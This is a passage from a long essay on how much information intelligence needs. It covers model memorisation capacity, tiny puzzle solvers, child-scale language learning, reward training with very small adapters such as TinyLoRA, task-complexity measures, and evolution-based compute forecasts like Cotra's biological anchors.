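Morris and colleagues saw something like this switch when they trained models on ordinary text. The models first memorised particular passages, and once their capacity was full, they memorised less of each and relied more on general patterns. Large training runs use far more text than a model can memorise, so the model has to rely largely on general patterns. For example, Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can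 store about one bit for every 500 tokens of training text.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks developers could push this much further. In June 2025 he proposed a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters, built to hold as little encyclopaedic knowledge as possible in exchange for greater ability. It wouldn't store the date on which William the Conqueror's reign ended, but it would recognise the name and could look the date up. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that October, he guessed that in 20 years a good core might need only a billion parameters. He argued that current models are so large because most of the internet text they learn from is rubbish, and storing it takes up much of their capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li's junk-data result gives this some support, but they also found that marking the useful passages with a special token reduced the loss from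 a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, which is a much simpler remedy than building a new kind of model.

Microsoft's Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, shows that a model can match a much larger one in skill while knowing far fewer facts. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024), Phi-4 scored 80% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and OpenAI's larger GPT-4o scored 75%. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, Phi-4 scored 3% and GPT-4o 39%. Part of that gap arose because Microsoft trained Phi-4 to decline questions it couldn't answer.

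But Phi-4 learned largely from text written by larger models, including GPT-4o. Its size shows how compactly a network can hold mathematical skill when a larger model helps teach it, but that larger model also had to be trained. It is also unclear how much knowledge a core can lose before its reasoning suffers. A doctor who could look up every disease but remembered none wouldn't know which one to look up. Karpathy's core avoids the worst of this problem by keeping a vague familiarity with many things, but nobody knows how many bits that takes.

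### Two very small puzzle solvers

Puzzles that require almost no knowledge are a cleaner test. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI, a collection François Chollet introduced in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

Isaac Liao and Albert Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, built a solver called CompressARC that learns nothing before it is given a puzzle. It starts with a fresh network of 76,000 parameters and trains it on that one puzzle, with the answer missing. The network turns random numbers into grids. Training reduces the total number of bits needed to specify the random numbers and to correct the network's mistakes on the visible grids. The network also fills in the missing grid, which is its answer. The idea is that the shortest description of the visible grids will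 probably contain the puzzle's rule, because a rule that explains several grids saves bits on all of them.

CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and about 35% of the easier training set, even though it had no training data beyond the puzzle it was solving. It took around 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card. But Liao and Gu built a good deal of knowledge into the network's structure. They designed it to treat different rotations and colourings of a grid alike unless the puzzle distinguishes between them, and they included operations that suit puzzles about lines and shapes. The parameter count doesn't include this design information. CompressARC also fails at puzzles that involve counting or repeating a step many times.

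The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung described in *Less is More* (2025), has 7 million parameters and only two layers. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, and applies the same small network repeatedly to improve both. A network that runs many times can do the work of a much deeper one, so the model uses fewer parameters but more computation. It scored 45% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 8% on the harder second version. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on puzzles that were not public, it scored 40% and 6%. Many large language models of the time did worse, but newer ones score much higher, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reaching about 90% on the first version in December 2025.

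Unlike CompressARC, the Tiny Recursive Model trains on hundreds of puzzles, each in about a thousand altered copies with the colours changed or the grids turned. Its training data include the example pairs from the test puzzles, but not the test answers. Each copy has its own learned label, and the count of 7 million parameters excludes the table of labels. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar et al., 2025) found that accuracy fell to zero when the model was given a blank or wrong label. It also found that running the model on a thousand altered versions of a puzzle and taking a vote added about 11 percentage points to the score.

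So the network infers a puzzle's rule mostly during training, and the label records part of the result. A person would infer the rule when reading the new puzzle. The two solvers are good evidence that a narrow kind of abstract reasoning can fit into a few megabytes or less. But neither can read a sentence, so they are weak evidence about how small a general cognitive core could be.

### A child's words and a model's

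Children learn to speak from far fewer words than language models are trained on. Warstadt and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, estimate that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, which is under 100 million by age 13. A language model trained on 15 trillion tokens gets about 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many.

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train the best language model on no more than 100 million words. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. Given pairs of sentences that differed in one point of grammar, it rated the correct sentence as more likely about 86% of the time, close to the rate at which people agree. On a test of basic knowledge about the physical and social world, it scored about 58%, where guessing gives 50%. The number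 of words a child hears is apparently enough for a model to learn much of English grammar, but not how the world works. Many entrants had trained on the same text a great many times, so the organisers limited training to ten passes in 2025.

Some researchers also count what children see, hear and touch as data. At a billion bits per second, the eyes deliver more bits in a day than 15 trillion tokens of text contain. The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* argues that nearly all of this input is redundant. It also argues that the bandwidth of the senses can't be critical, because deaf and blind people often have normal fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems). It doubts that children learn faster because they choose what to learn, since they will happily watch one video hundreds of times.

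That leaves two main explanations. One is Zador's view that evolution has already done much of the learning. Karpathy agrees. In the October 2025 interview, he described pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution that gives a network the starting point animals inherit. If they are right, a fair comparison would set the model's trillions of words against the experience of a child and all its ancestors.

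The other explanation is that people have a better way of learning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, argued for it in an interview with Patel in November 2025. He accepted that evolution could have helped us greatly with seeing and moving. But he argued that reading, mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them, and people still learn them reliably from little data. He took this as a sign that our method of learning is itself better.

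A supporter of the first view can answer that new skills reuse old abilities. Worden argues this about language, and mathematics may draw on an inherited sense of space and number. Sutskever's argument is strongest against the idea that people are born with a long list of facts. It is weaker against the idea that they start with some general inherited ability to represent objects, causes and other people.

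The size of the genome gives another reason to doubt that inheritance explains the whole gap. Suppose an ideal learner considers every possible program for predicting text and favours short ones. One of those programs consists of our 80 megabytes of functional DNA, a decoder for it and whatever a child does with it. If the decoder adds little, starting without the inheritance adds at most about 6.4 × 10^8 bits to the ideal learner's total prediction error. If its predictions were half a bit per word worse than the child's, it would have to catch up within about 1.3 billion words. Language models are trained on thousands of times more than that. Some of the excess goes into knowledge that no child has, but much of it probably reflects training methods that are far from ideal. But the ideal learner, like Shannon's perfect chess machine, needs unlimited computing power, so this doesn't show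 that a much better method is practical.

No one has found a learning method in the brain that works better than backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a network's parameters. According to the essay on catapulting, learning rules modelled on real neurons have done no better in any comparison so far. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop backpropagation, has suggested that GPT-4 may have a much better learning algorithm than we do. The essay also reports that artificial networks learn about as efficiently as brains in narrow tests with equal data.

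The essay's own explanation is that larger networks learn more from each example, and by a very loose count the brain has about 100 trillion parameters, a thousand times as many as GPT-3. The essay proposes training enormous networks on small, varied and carefully filtered collections of text, with large adjustments at each step, to force them to learn general rules and memorise little. It calls the proposal speculative, and testing it would require training models with trillions of parameters.

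In 1986, Landauer similarly speculated that people can recall facts flexibly and creatively because the brain's capacity is much larger than what it has to store. If that is right, the contents of a mind could fit on a memory stick even though the machine that learned them from a child's experience needed 10,000 times as much storage and correspondingly more computing power.

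## How few bits does it take to bring out an ability in a trained model?

Turing thought that rewards and punishments alone would be a poor way to teach a machine, because each one carries at most about one bit. Developers now teach language models to reason largely through rewards. They give a pretrained model problems with checkable answers, let it write out its working, and reward it when the final answer is right. This has made models much better at mathematics and programming. In one 2026 experiment, the change that this training made to the model fitted into 26 bytes.

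### One bit per attempt

A right-or-wrong reward carries a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability p, the average is

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p) bits.

This falls to 0.08 bits when the model succeeds on 1% or 99% of its attempts, and to zero when it always fails.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) explains why policy gradient, the usual training method, can't extract more from each attempt. After an attempt, the training program computes an adjustment to every parameter that would make the model more likely to write the same thing again. It then multiplies all of these adjustments by one number, which is positive if the attempt earned more than the average reward and negative if it earned less. The adjustments depend only on the model and what it wrote, so any new information about the task has to come from the multiplier.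 A multiplier with B possible values carries at most log2 B bits, however large the model is. Other ways of training by reward could get more from each attempt, for example by also training the model to predict how its surroundings will respond.

A worked example carries more because the model learns to predict every token of it. Thinking Machines Lab gives roughly one bit per token as typical, so a 300-token solution carries about 300 bits. For large training runs, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining, but less than one bit per 10,000 tokens when a model earns a single reward for a long chain of reasoning. The gap grows to a factor of about a million for tasks that take a million tokens per attempt. The essay also notes that these figures are upper limits, and that some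 bits, such as whether a solution worked, are usually worth more than others, such as the wording of a hasty forum comment.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to predict that training by reward will need a much smaller change to the model than training on worked examples. It argues that most of the bits in a worked example are irrelevant to solving the problem. For instance, the example's writer may have chosen "so" or "therefore", or added the apples before the oranges. Nothing in the text marks which choices matter, so the model has to learn them all. With rewards, habits that lead to right answers score higher on average, while the effects of incidental wording cancel out over many attempts.

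### Thirteen trained numbers

A language model keeps most of its parameters in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Full fine-tuning can change every number. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + AB.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. If A is a single column and B a single row, training adjusts only 8,192 numbers. The adapter's rank is the width of A, which is 1 in this case. Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards could supply at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters, which should be more than enough to store that information, and it did as well as full fine-tuning.

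Morris and colleagues wanted adapters far smaller than that, and their method, TinyLoRA, gets there in four steps:

1. It breaks W down into separate directions, ordered by how strongly W acts along each, and keeps the strongest two. In symbols, W ≈ UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold the directions and Σ holds their strengths.
2. It changes W only by remixing those directions, so that W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ. Here R is a grid of two rows and two columns, which leaves four numbers to train per matrix.
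3. It replaces R with a weighted sum of random grids P₁, P₂ and so on, which never change. Training sets only the weights v₁, v₂ and so on.
4. It lets many matrices share the same weights.

The complete rule is

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

The 7-billion-parameter model in the main experiment has 196 of these matrices. Training sets 13 numbers, and each number controls the strength of a fixed adjustment in about 15 of the matrices. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 208 bits.

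The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. The researchers used GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. After reward training of 13 numbers, the model solved 91% of problems it had not trained on, and after reward training of 120 numbers, it solved 95%. Training on worked examples gave 83% and 84% with the same counts, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reward training.

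During training, the model attempted each of 7,500 problems four times on each of three passes, and so received 90,000 rewards. These could carry at most 90,000 bits, over 400 times what the adapter can hold. At success rates between 76% and 91%, the formula for H(p) lowers that maximum to between 39,000 and 72,000 bits. The method also compares attempts at the same problem with one another, so the model learns nothing from a problem when all four attempts succeed. Most of the remaining bits must have been redundant or wasted. Stored answers can't explain the result, since 208 bits can't hold the answers to 7,500 problems.

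The number of bits may explain less of the poor results from worked examples than Morris and colleagues suggest. The model being trained did not write those examples, and they acknowledge that training on a model's own answers might give different results. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) tried something close to this. They trained a large adapter by reward, then used the resulting model as a teacher to give feedback on every token written by a student with a TinyLoRA adapter. In mathematics, the student earned about 10% more reward than one that learned from rewards directly for the same number of steps. A tiny adapter can evidently learn well from a signal with many bits, at least when the signal concerns the model's own answers.

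### What was the starting score?

Morris and colleagues give two different starting scores for the same model. In the text, it is 76%, so 13 numbers add 15 percentage points and remove over 60% of the errors. In the results table, it is 88.2% and rises to 91.8% after training, a gain of 3.6 points that removes about 30% of the errors.

The table's figure probably belongs to another model. Morris and colleagues took their starting scores from Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), *SimpleRL-Zoo*, which lists the same row of numbers for Qwen2.5-7B before instruction training. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 91.6% for the Instruct model without further training, about the same as its score with the 13 trained numbers. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the report lists 75.5% for the Instruct model, and the version with 13 trained numbers scored 74.6% on a sample of 500 of those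 problems.

Differences in how the instructions are worded, or in how a marking program finds the final answer, could explain why one model scores both 76% and 91.6%. If so, training those 208 bits may have taught the model little more than how to format its answers for this test. Until someone tests the model before and after training under identical conditions, the experiment is good evidence that a few hundred bits can restore a model's best performance, but weak evidence that they can raise it.

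Other results in the paper don't depend on this starting score. Meta's Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Larger Qwen models needed fewer trained numbers than smaller ones to get within 5% of full fine-tuning's performance. We should expect this if the ability is mostly in the model already, because the adapter has less to add to a better model.

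### Task complexity

A prompt, a set of examples and an adapter can all make a model better at a task. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to compare them. The superficial alignment hypothesis comes from a 2023 paper by Chunting Zhou and colleagues, who turned a pretrained model into a good assistant with only 1,000 examples. They proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style of answer to use. Critics replied that performance often keeps rising well beyond 1,000 examples, and both sides used words such as "knowledge" loosely.

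Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace these words with a number. The complexity of task T at score δ, given a model with parameters θ, is

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ.

This is a form of conditional complexity that allows for imperfect answers. In these terms, the hypothesis is that a short program with access to a pretrained model can do many tasks that no short program can do alone.

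Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but the length of any working program is an upper limit. The researchers built three kinds of program. The first contains a prompt with a few examples. The second contains training examples, compressed with the help of the model itself, and fine-tunes the model on them before answering. The third contains a ready-made adapter. The length includes the Python script and its data but not standard software libraries. The scripts alone took between about 2,000 and 8,400 bits, so by this measure the 13 trained numbers would be a small part of any program that contained them.

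The tasks were GSM8K, translation from English to French, and following instructions such as "do not use commas". The models were SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and two sizes of Olmo3, with 7 and 32 billion. Straight after pretraining, they scored between 3% and 30% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, was enough to raise the largest model's score to 72%. For French, a 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one.

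The last few points took more bits. The 7-billion-parameter model needed about 600 kilobytes to reach its best score on GSM8K and 3 megabytes for following instructions. The figure for SmolLM3 on GSM8K was 6.2 gigabytes, which is surely far more than it needed. That is about the size of the whole model, which suggests that the program stored a new set of parameters. A program could instead contain the training data, which compressed to about 4 megabytes, and repeat the fine-tuning to reach much the same parameters.

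The researchers then repeated the measurements on models that had been through post-training, the further stages that turn a pretrained model into a finished assistant. These models scored higher, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) hardly improved their scores. The paper's conclusion gives the figure as under one kilobyte.

| Model | Bits added | Score on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
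| Olmo3 32B, pretrained | 4,358 | 72% |
| Olmo3 32B, pretrained | 1.2 million | 78% |
| Olmo3 7B, pretrained | 5 million | 68% |
| SmolLM3 3B, pretrained | 50 billion, probably far too high | 58% |
| SmolLM3 3B, post-trained | about 10,000 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, post-trained (Morris and colleagues) | 208, plus the code | 91% |

Post-training moved information out of the program and into the model, without making school mathematics any simpler. The post-training data for Olmo3 came to 45 billion tokens, or 180 gigabytes, and the data for both model families included the GSM8K training problems. A program that can use a model trained on those problems has less left to specify.

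### One example or a thousand

Several experiments from 2025 limited the number of examples instead of the size of the update. Morris and colleagues cite two such studies. Ye and colleagues found that about a thousand worked solutions were enough to train a model to reason. Wang and colleagues used rewards on a single problem to raise Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36% to 73.6% on a test of competition mathematics. They later reported that all but 8.6 points of this gain came from putting answers in the right format.

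Training on one problem can provide more than one bit, because the model attempts it repeatedly and each attempt earns a reward. But the result has a short description, since the problem and the training code are enough to reproduce it from the original model. Wang and colleagues also chose their problem for how well it worked. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) instead drew between 8 and 2,048 problems at random, and found that some models improved on new problems while others soon had nothing left to learn.

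Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model takes in from its examples. Before the model trains on each one, they record how many bits it would need to write down the correct answer. They add these up for all n examples and subtract what the finished model would need for n new ones:

EDL = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_n) − n × L_final.

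Suppose a model starts at 3 bits per answer and ends at 1 after 100 examples. If it improves steadily, it absorbs about 100 bits. If it drops to 1 bit right after the first example, it absorbs only 2 bits, although its starting and final scores are the same in both cases. Donoway and colleagues associate the sudden drop with eliciting an ability the model already had, and slow improvement with teaching it a new one. They caution that part of an early drop may just be the model learning the answer format.

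Related experiments suggest that eliciting is common. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that a few bits in a single example often bring out a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) finds that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

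### Is reasoning therefore cheap?

All these figures assume a pretrained model is already available. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues started from random parameters, Olmo3 7B scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. They prove that a task's complexity without the model is at most its complexity with the model plus the length of a description of the model. For Olmo3 7B, that description takes about 11 gigabytes after ordinary file compression. A far shorter program for school mathematics may exist, but these experiments don't reveal one.

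Pretraining also accounts for nearly all of the computation. If the 90,000 answers in the TinyLoRA experiment averaged 300 tokens, generating them and learning from them took around 10^18 operations. Pretraining the same model on Alibaba's 18 trillion tokens took about 8 × 10^23, several hundred thousand times as many. Shrinking the adapter doesn't make fine-tuning take much less computation, because the computer still has to run the whole model. Thinking Machines Lab calculates that LoRA needs about two-thirds of the operations of full fine-tuning for each pass over the data.

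A small update can also increase the computation a model uses. Morris and colleagues suggest that their 13 numbers may mainly have made the model write longer answers, which is known to help with mathematics. When Zeng and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Math-7B by reward, its score more than tripled, but its answers grew from about 300 tokens to over 1,200. Making a model write longer answers takes very few bits, but here it roughly quadrupled the computation per answer.

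Some gains may not reflect reasoning. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen2.5 had probably seen many of the standard test problems in pretraining. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of the text of problems from MATH-500, a popular test, it completed more than half of them word for word. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, Alibaba removed any training text that shared a sequence of at least 13 tokens with a test problem, if the sequence made up at least 60% of the shorter text. But a thoroughly reworded problem would get through this filter.

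Even rewards that carry no information about the task can raise a model's score. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, regardless of its answers. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24 points. The researchers found that the training method tends to strengthen whatever a model already does most often. This model often works through problems by writing computer code, which works well for it, and random rewards made it do so more often. Llama models gained little or nothing. Wu and colleagues found that only correct rewards brought steady improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have seen.

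Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so a model that gains 21 points in mathematics after training on them probably already had the ability and used it unreliably. The number of bits in the training signal therefore doesn't measure how much information the ability needs.

### Eliciting an ability or creating one

Researchers disagree about whether reward training can do more than this. They often test it with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of a model's k attempts succeeds. If training only makes a model choose its good answers more reliably, the original model should catch up with the trained one when k is large.

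In several experiments, the original models caught up with the reward-trained ones when both had many attempts at a problem. DeepSeek's researchers reported in 2024 that reward training improved single answers but not the range of problems a model could solve. In the 2025 paper *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues found that the original models overtook the trained ones when both had many attempts. Training had made the models more consistent but narrowed the range of approaches they tried.

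Zeng and colleagues found the opposite with Mistral-Small-24B. After training on about 8,000 problems, the model scored 13 to 30 points higher than the original at every number of attempts up to 128. On a set of olympiad problems, the share of its answers that showed habits such as checking a result or going back to try another approach rose from almost none to about half. The Qwen models of 7 and 32 billion parameters showed these habits from the start and changed little. This difference between models may partly explain the disagreement, since many of the experiments used Qwen and training can only add what a model lacks. But 128 attempts is not very many, and the original Mistral model may have failed some problems because it didn't follow instructions.

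Longer training strengthens the case that rewards can add abilities. In *ProRL*, also from 2025, researchers at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, logic puzzles and other tasks. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the original never solved, however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original was weakest. Where the original was already strong, training sometimes didn't widen the range of problems it could solve.

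Both sets of results make sense if we treat the difference as one of degree. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts is about 10 bits away from solving it reliably, and training with rewards can find and strengthen the rare success. If a solution needs four unfamiliar steps, and the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking each, it will take all four once in 10^12 attempts, which is too rare for any training run to find by luck. But if training on easier problems rewards the steps separately, each can become common before the model needs to combine them, much as a 40-bit trait can evolve in ten steps of four bits. Zeng and colleagues found that training failed unless the difficulty of the problems suited the model.

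Longer runs also deliver more bits. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was one of the first large models to learn long chains of reasoning from rewards alone. It made 5.3 million attempts, according to Thinking Machines Lab. At one bit per attempt, its rewards carried at most 660 kilobytes, which is over 25,000 times the size of the 13-number update but less than a hundredth of our functional DNA.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay suggests that a channel this narrow may limit how many things a model learns rather than how well it learns each of them. DeepMind's programs for Go and Atari games became far better than any person at the games they practised, yet training on one Atari game usually got in the way of learning another. On this view, developers can use rewards to take a model well beyond human ability in mathematics or programming, but should expect less improvement in subjects they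 haven't chosen to train. Zhu and colleagues offer some support for real but local gains. They use the shortness of an adapter's description to prove a minimum score on new problems from the same source. With m training problems and an adapter of C bits, the main allowance for error is roughly

√(C ln 2 / 2m).

That is about 7 percentage points for 6,000 bits and 456,000 mathematics problems. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed scores were 9 to 51 points above the original model's. The guarantee covers only problems from the same sources, and it holds only if the original model had not trained on those problems. Several of the problem collections were public years before the model's release.

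## If the design is short, how hard is it to find?

Ten bits are easy to find by trial and error because about a thousand attempts are enough, but every additional bit doubles the work. A 1,000-bit program is only 125 bytes, about as long as a long sentence, but there are 2^1000, or roughly 10^301, strings of that length. Testing a trillion strings per second for every atom in the observable universe since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^110 of them.

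The functional part of our genome holds about 640 million bits. Nobody could find a design of that length by trying every possibility, so how hard it is to find one depends on what guides the search.

### Trying every program

A searcher who tests programs one at a time soon meets one that never stops, and no general method can pick out such programs in advance. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a way around this for any problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. The searcher runs all programs side by side and gives each program of l bits a share 2^−l of the total running time. (No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the shares from adding up to more than one.) If some program of l bits can produce a solution and check it in t steps, the whole search succeeds within about

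2^l × t steps.

Finding a 20-bit program that needs a million steps to run takes about 10^12 steps of search, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. A 1,000-bit program with the same running time takes 10^307 steps to find.

Levin's search is still optimal in a technical sense. The factor 2^l depends on the program and not on the size of the problem, so the search stays within a constant factor of the best program as problems grow, though the constant is enormous. The logarithm of the search time is l + log2 t, which is Levin's variant of Kolmogorov complexity. It is the right measure of how long a blind search takes to find a program, but a poor guide to how long the program takes to run. For intelligence, t would also have to include the time to train and test each candidate.

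### What makes real searches shorter

A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 40 tries. Feedback on partial success shortens the search for a program in the same way. Suppose a 1,000-bit program consists of 100 ten-bit pieces, and each correct piece improves the score by itself. Then 100 × 2^10, or about 100,000, trials are enough. Without the intermediate scores, the search could take 2^1000, or about 10^301, trials.

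Training a neural network uses much more detailed feedback about partial success. The gradient shows, for every parameter at once, whether a small increase would raise or lower the model's error, and by how much. Calculating it takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model, so training takes 6 operations per parameter for each token, while running takes 2. Without gradients, a developer could change one parameter slightly, run the model again, and repeat this for every other parameter. With a billion parameters, one round of adjustments would take a billion runs instead of the equivalent of three.

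But gradients only work on quantities that can change by tiny amounts. Nobody can change a line of code by 1%, and most single-character changes break it. So people can use gradients to find a model's parameters quickly once somebody has chosen the network and the learning method, but they have found learning methods mostly by having ideas and running experiments.

A hint that rules out half the remaining candidates provides one bit of information, and 100 bits of hints make a blind search about 10^30 times shorter. AI researchers have already taken one large hint from the brain, since artificial neural networks began in the 1940s as simplified models of nerve cells. Steven Byrnes expects many more. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he writes that once people understand in outline how the brain figures things out, they will have a "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 papers that describe the details.

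### Evolution's search in numbers

Evolution is the only search known to have produced a human brain, so several writers have used it to estimate how much computation such a search takes. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated the computation needed to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra worked at the time for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. Her forecast combined several guesses, each based on a biological quantity, and two of them treated training as a repeat of evolution.

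For the evolution anchor, Cotra added up the computation in the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons. The total is about 10^41 operations, nearly all of them in tiny worms, which vastly outnumber everything else with a brain. The genome anchor uses the length of the genome to estimate how much computation the search would take. It assumes a model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes, or about 750 million. It also assumes that, as in evolution, each candidate has to live for a long time before anyone can tell how good it is. This gives about 10^33 operations. If a human brain performs 10^15 operations per second, Cotra's central guess, that is as much computation as 400 million human lifetimes.

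Even so, evolution was far more effective than a blind search. Since 10^41 is about 2^136, a Levin search with the same amount of computation could find programs of at most 136 bits, even if it could run and check each one in a single step. Evolution produced about 640 million bits of functional DNA, which was possible only because many small changes were useful by themselves.

Critics have argued for both higher and lower estimates. Cotra counted only what happens inside nervous systems, but repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating the animals' environment, which could add many orders of magnitude. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* also argues that the figure may be a vast understatement. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt calculated how many operations living things could have performed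 if they had used all the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun. They got 2 × 10^40 at the efficiency of the human body and 6 × 10^40 at the efficiency of the brain, both slightly below Cotra's estimate. The two criticisms are compatible because sunlight limits how much computing animals can do, but a simulation would also have to calculate the motion of wind and water, which takes no computing in nature.

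Yudkowsky objected to the whole method. He thought evolution and human researchers search for designs so differently that the amount of computation one needs tells us very little about how much the other needs. He also expected people to discover new approaches long before they had enough computing power to imitate evolution. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reviews the dispute.

Cotra's combined forecast put human-level AI in the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander concluded that this date no longer seems plausible, though much of the reasoning had held up. The anchors themselves added little error, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. (Alexander gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 operations, but Cotra's figure was 10^41.) The largest error was in the estimate of how fast researchers would find better algorithms. Cotra assumed that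 training would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the measured rate was about 200%. Over ten years, the first rate makes training 14 times as efficient and the second 59,000 times.

Cotra based her rate mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years. She lowered it because she thought progress might be slower on a broader task, and she warned that she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model. Later research found that progress is faster on hard tasks, where more room for improvement remains. The rate of progress measures how productively people have searched for algorithms, and it suggests that they search far better than Cotra expected. But part of their success depends on text written by people, whose brains evolution had already designed.

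### Does evolution's success show that the search is easy?

We can't tell how hard it was for evolution to produce intelligence just from the fact that it succeeded on Earth. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012) explain why in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?*. Suppose that intelligent life evolves on only one suitable planet in 10^20. In a large enough universe it will still evolve somewhere, and everyone who asks how hard it was will live on one of those planets. They will look back on a history in which evolution succeeded, just as they would if it succeeded on every second planet. This leaves a gap in the argument that since evolution produced intelligence without foresight, engineers, who can plan, should manage it with much less effort.

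If the odds were one in 10^20, someone who repeated the process would need about 10^61 operations on average, instead of 10^41. That much luck is equivalent to about 66 bits, which is tiny compared with 80 megabytes of functional DNA. The genome bound also holds however lucky the discovery was, because the design still fits into the genome. A design can therefore be short and still be nearly impossible to find.

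Some of the evidence avoids this problem. Although our own ancestors had to become intelligent for us to ask the question, we could be here even if octopuses and crows had never become clever. Those animals developed their abilities largely separately from us, which suggests that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to fairly sophisticated behaviour without extraordinary luck. They don't show how hard it was to evolve a nervous system in the first place, since our last common ancestor with the octopus probably had one. Nor do they show much about how hard it is to get from sophisticated behaviour to language and science, which only our own line has done.

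Shulman and Bostrom also considered the timing of major steps in evolution, and found that the strength of the objection depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Some philosophers hold that your own existence is evidence for theories on which there are more observers. If they are right, intelligence probably evolves easily, because that would produce more observers, and the objection loses nearly all its force. On the main rival view, evidence such as octopus intelligence weakens the objection but doesn't remove it.

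### Designs too compact for engineers

The essay *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* argues that engineers can't build a working butterfly because butterflies are too simple, in the sense of being short to describe. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can swim towards food, repair its outer wall and copy itself with a genome of 1.25 megabytes, while Microsoft Word takes up 2.1 gigabytes.

Copying errors keep genomes short. The essay illustrates this with social media posts that people copy imperfectly, with a 1% chance of an error in each character. If each post gets ten copies, a post of 280 characters leaves an average of 0.6 perfect ones, so the original soon disappears. A post can survive only if it has fewer than about 230 characters. Watkins showed that sexual species can maintain far more information than this model allows. Copying errors don't limit the length of software, so programmers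 can write wasteful code.

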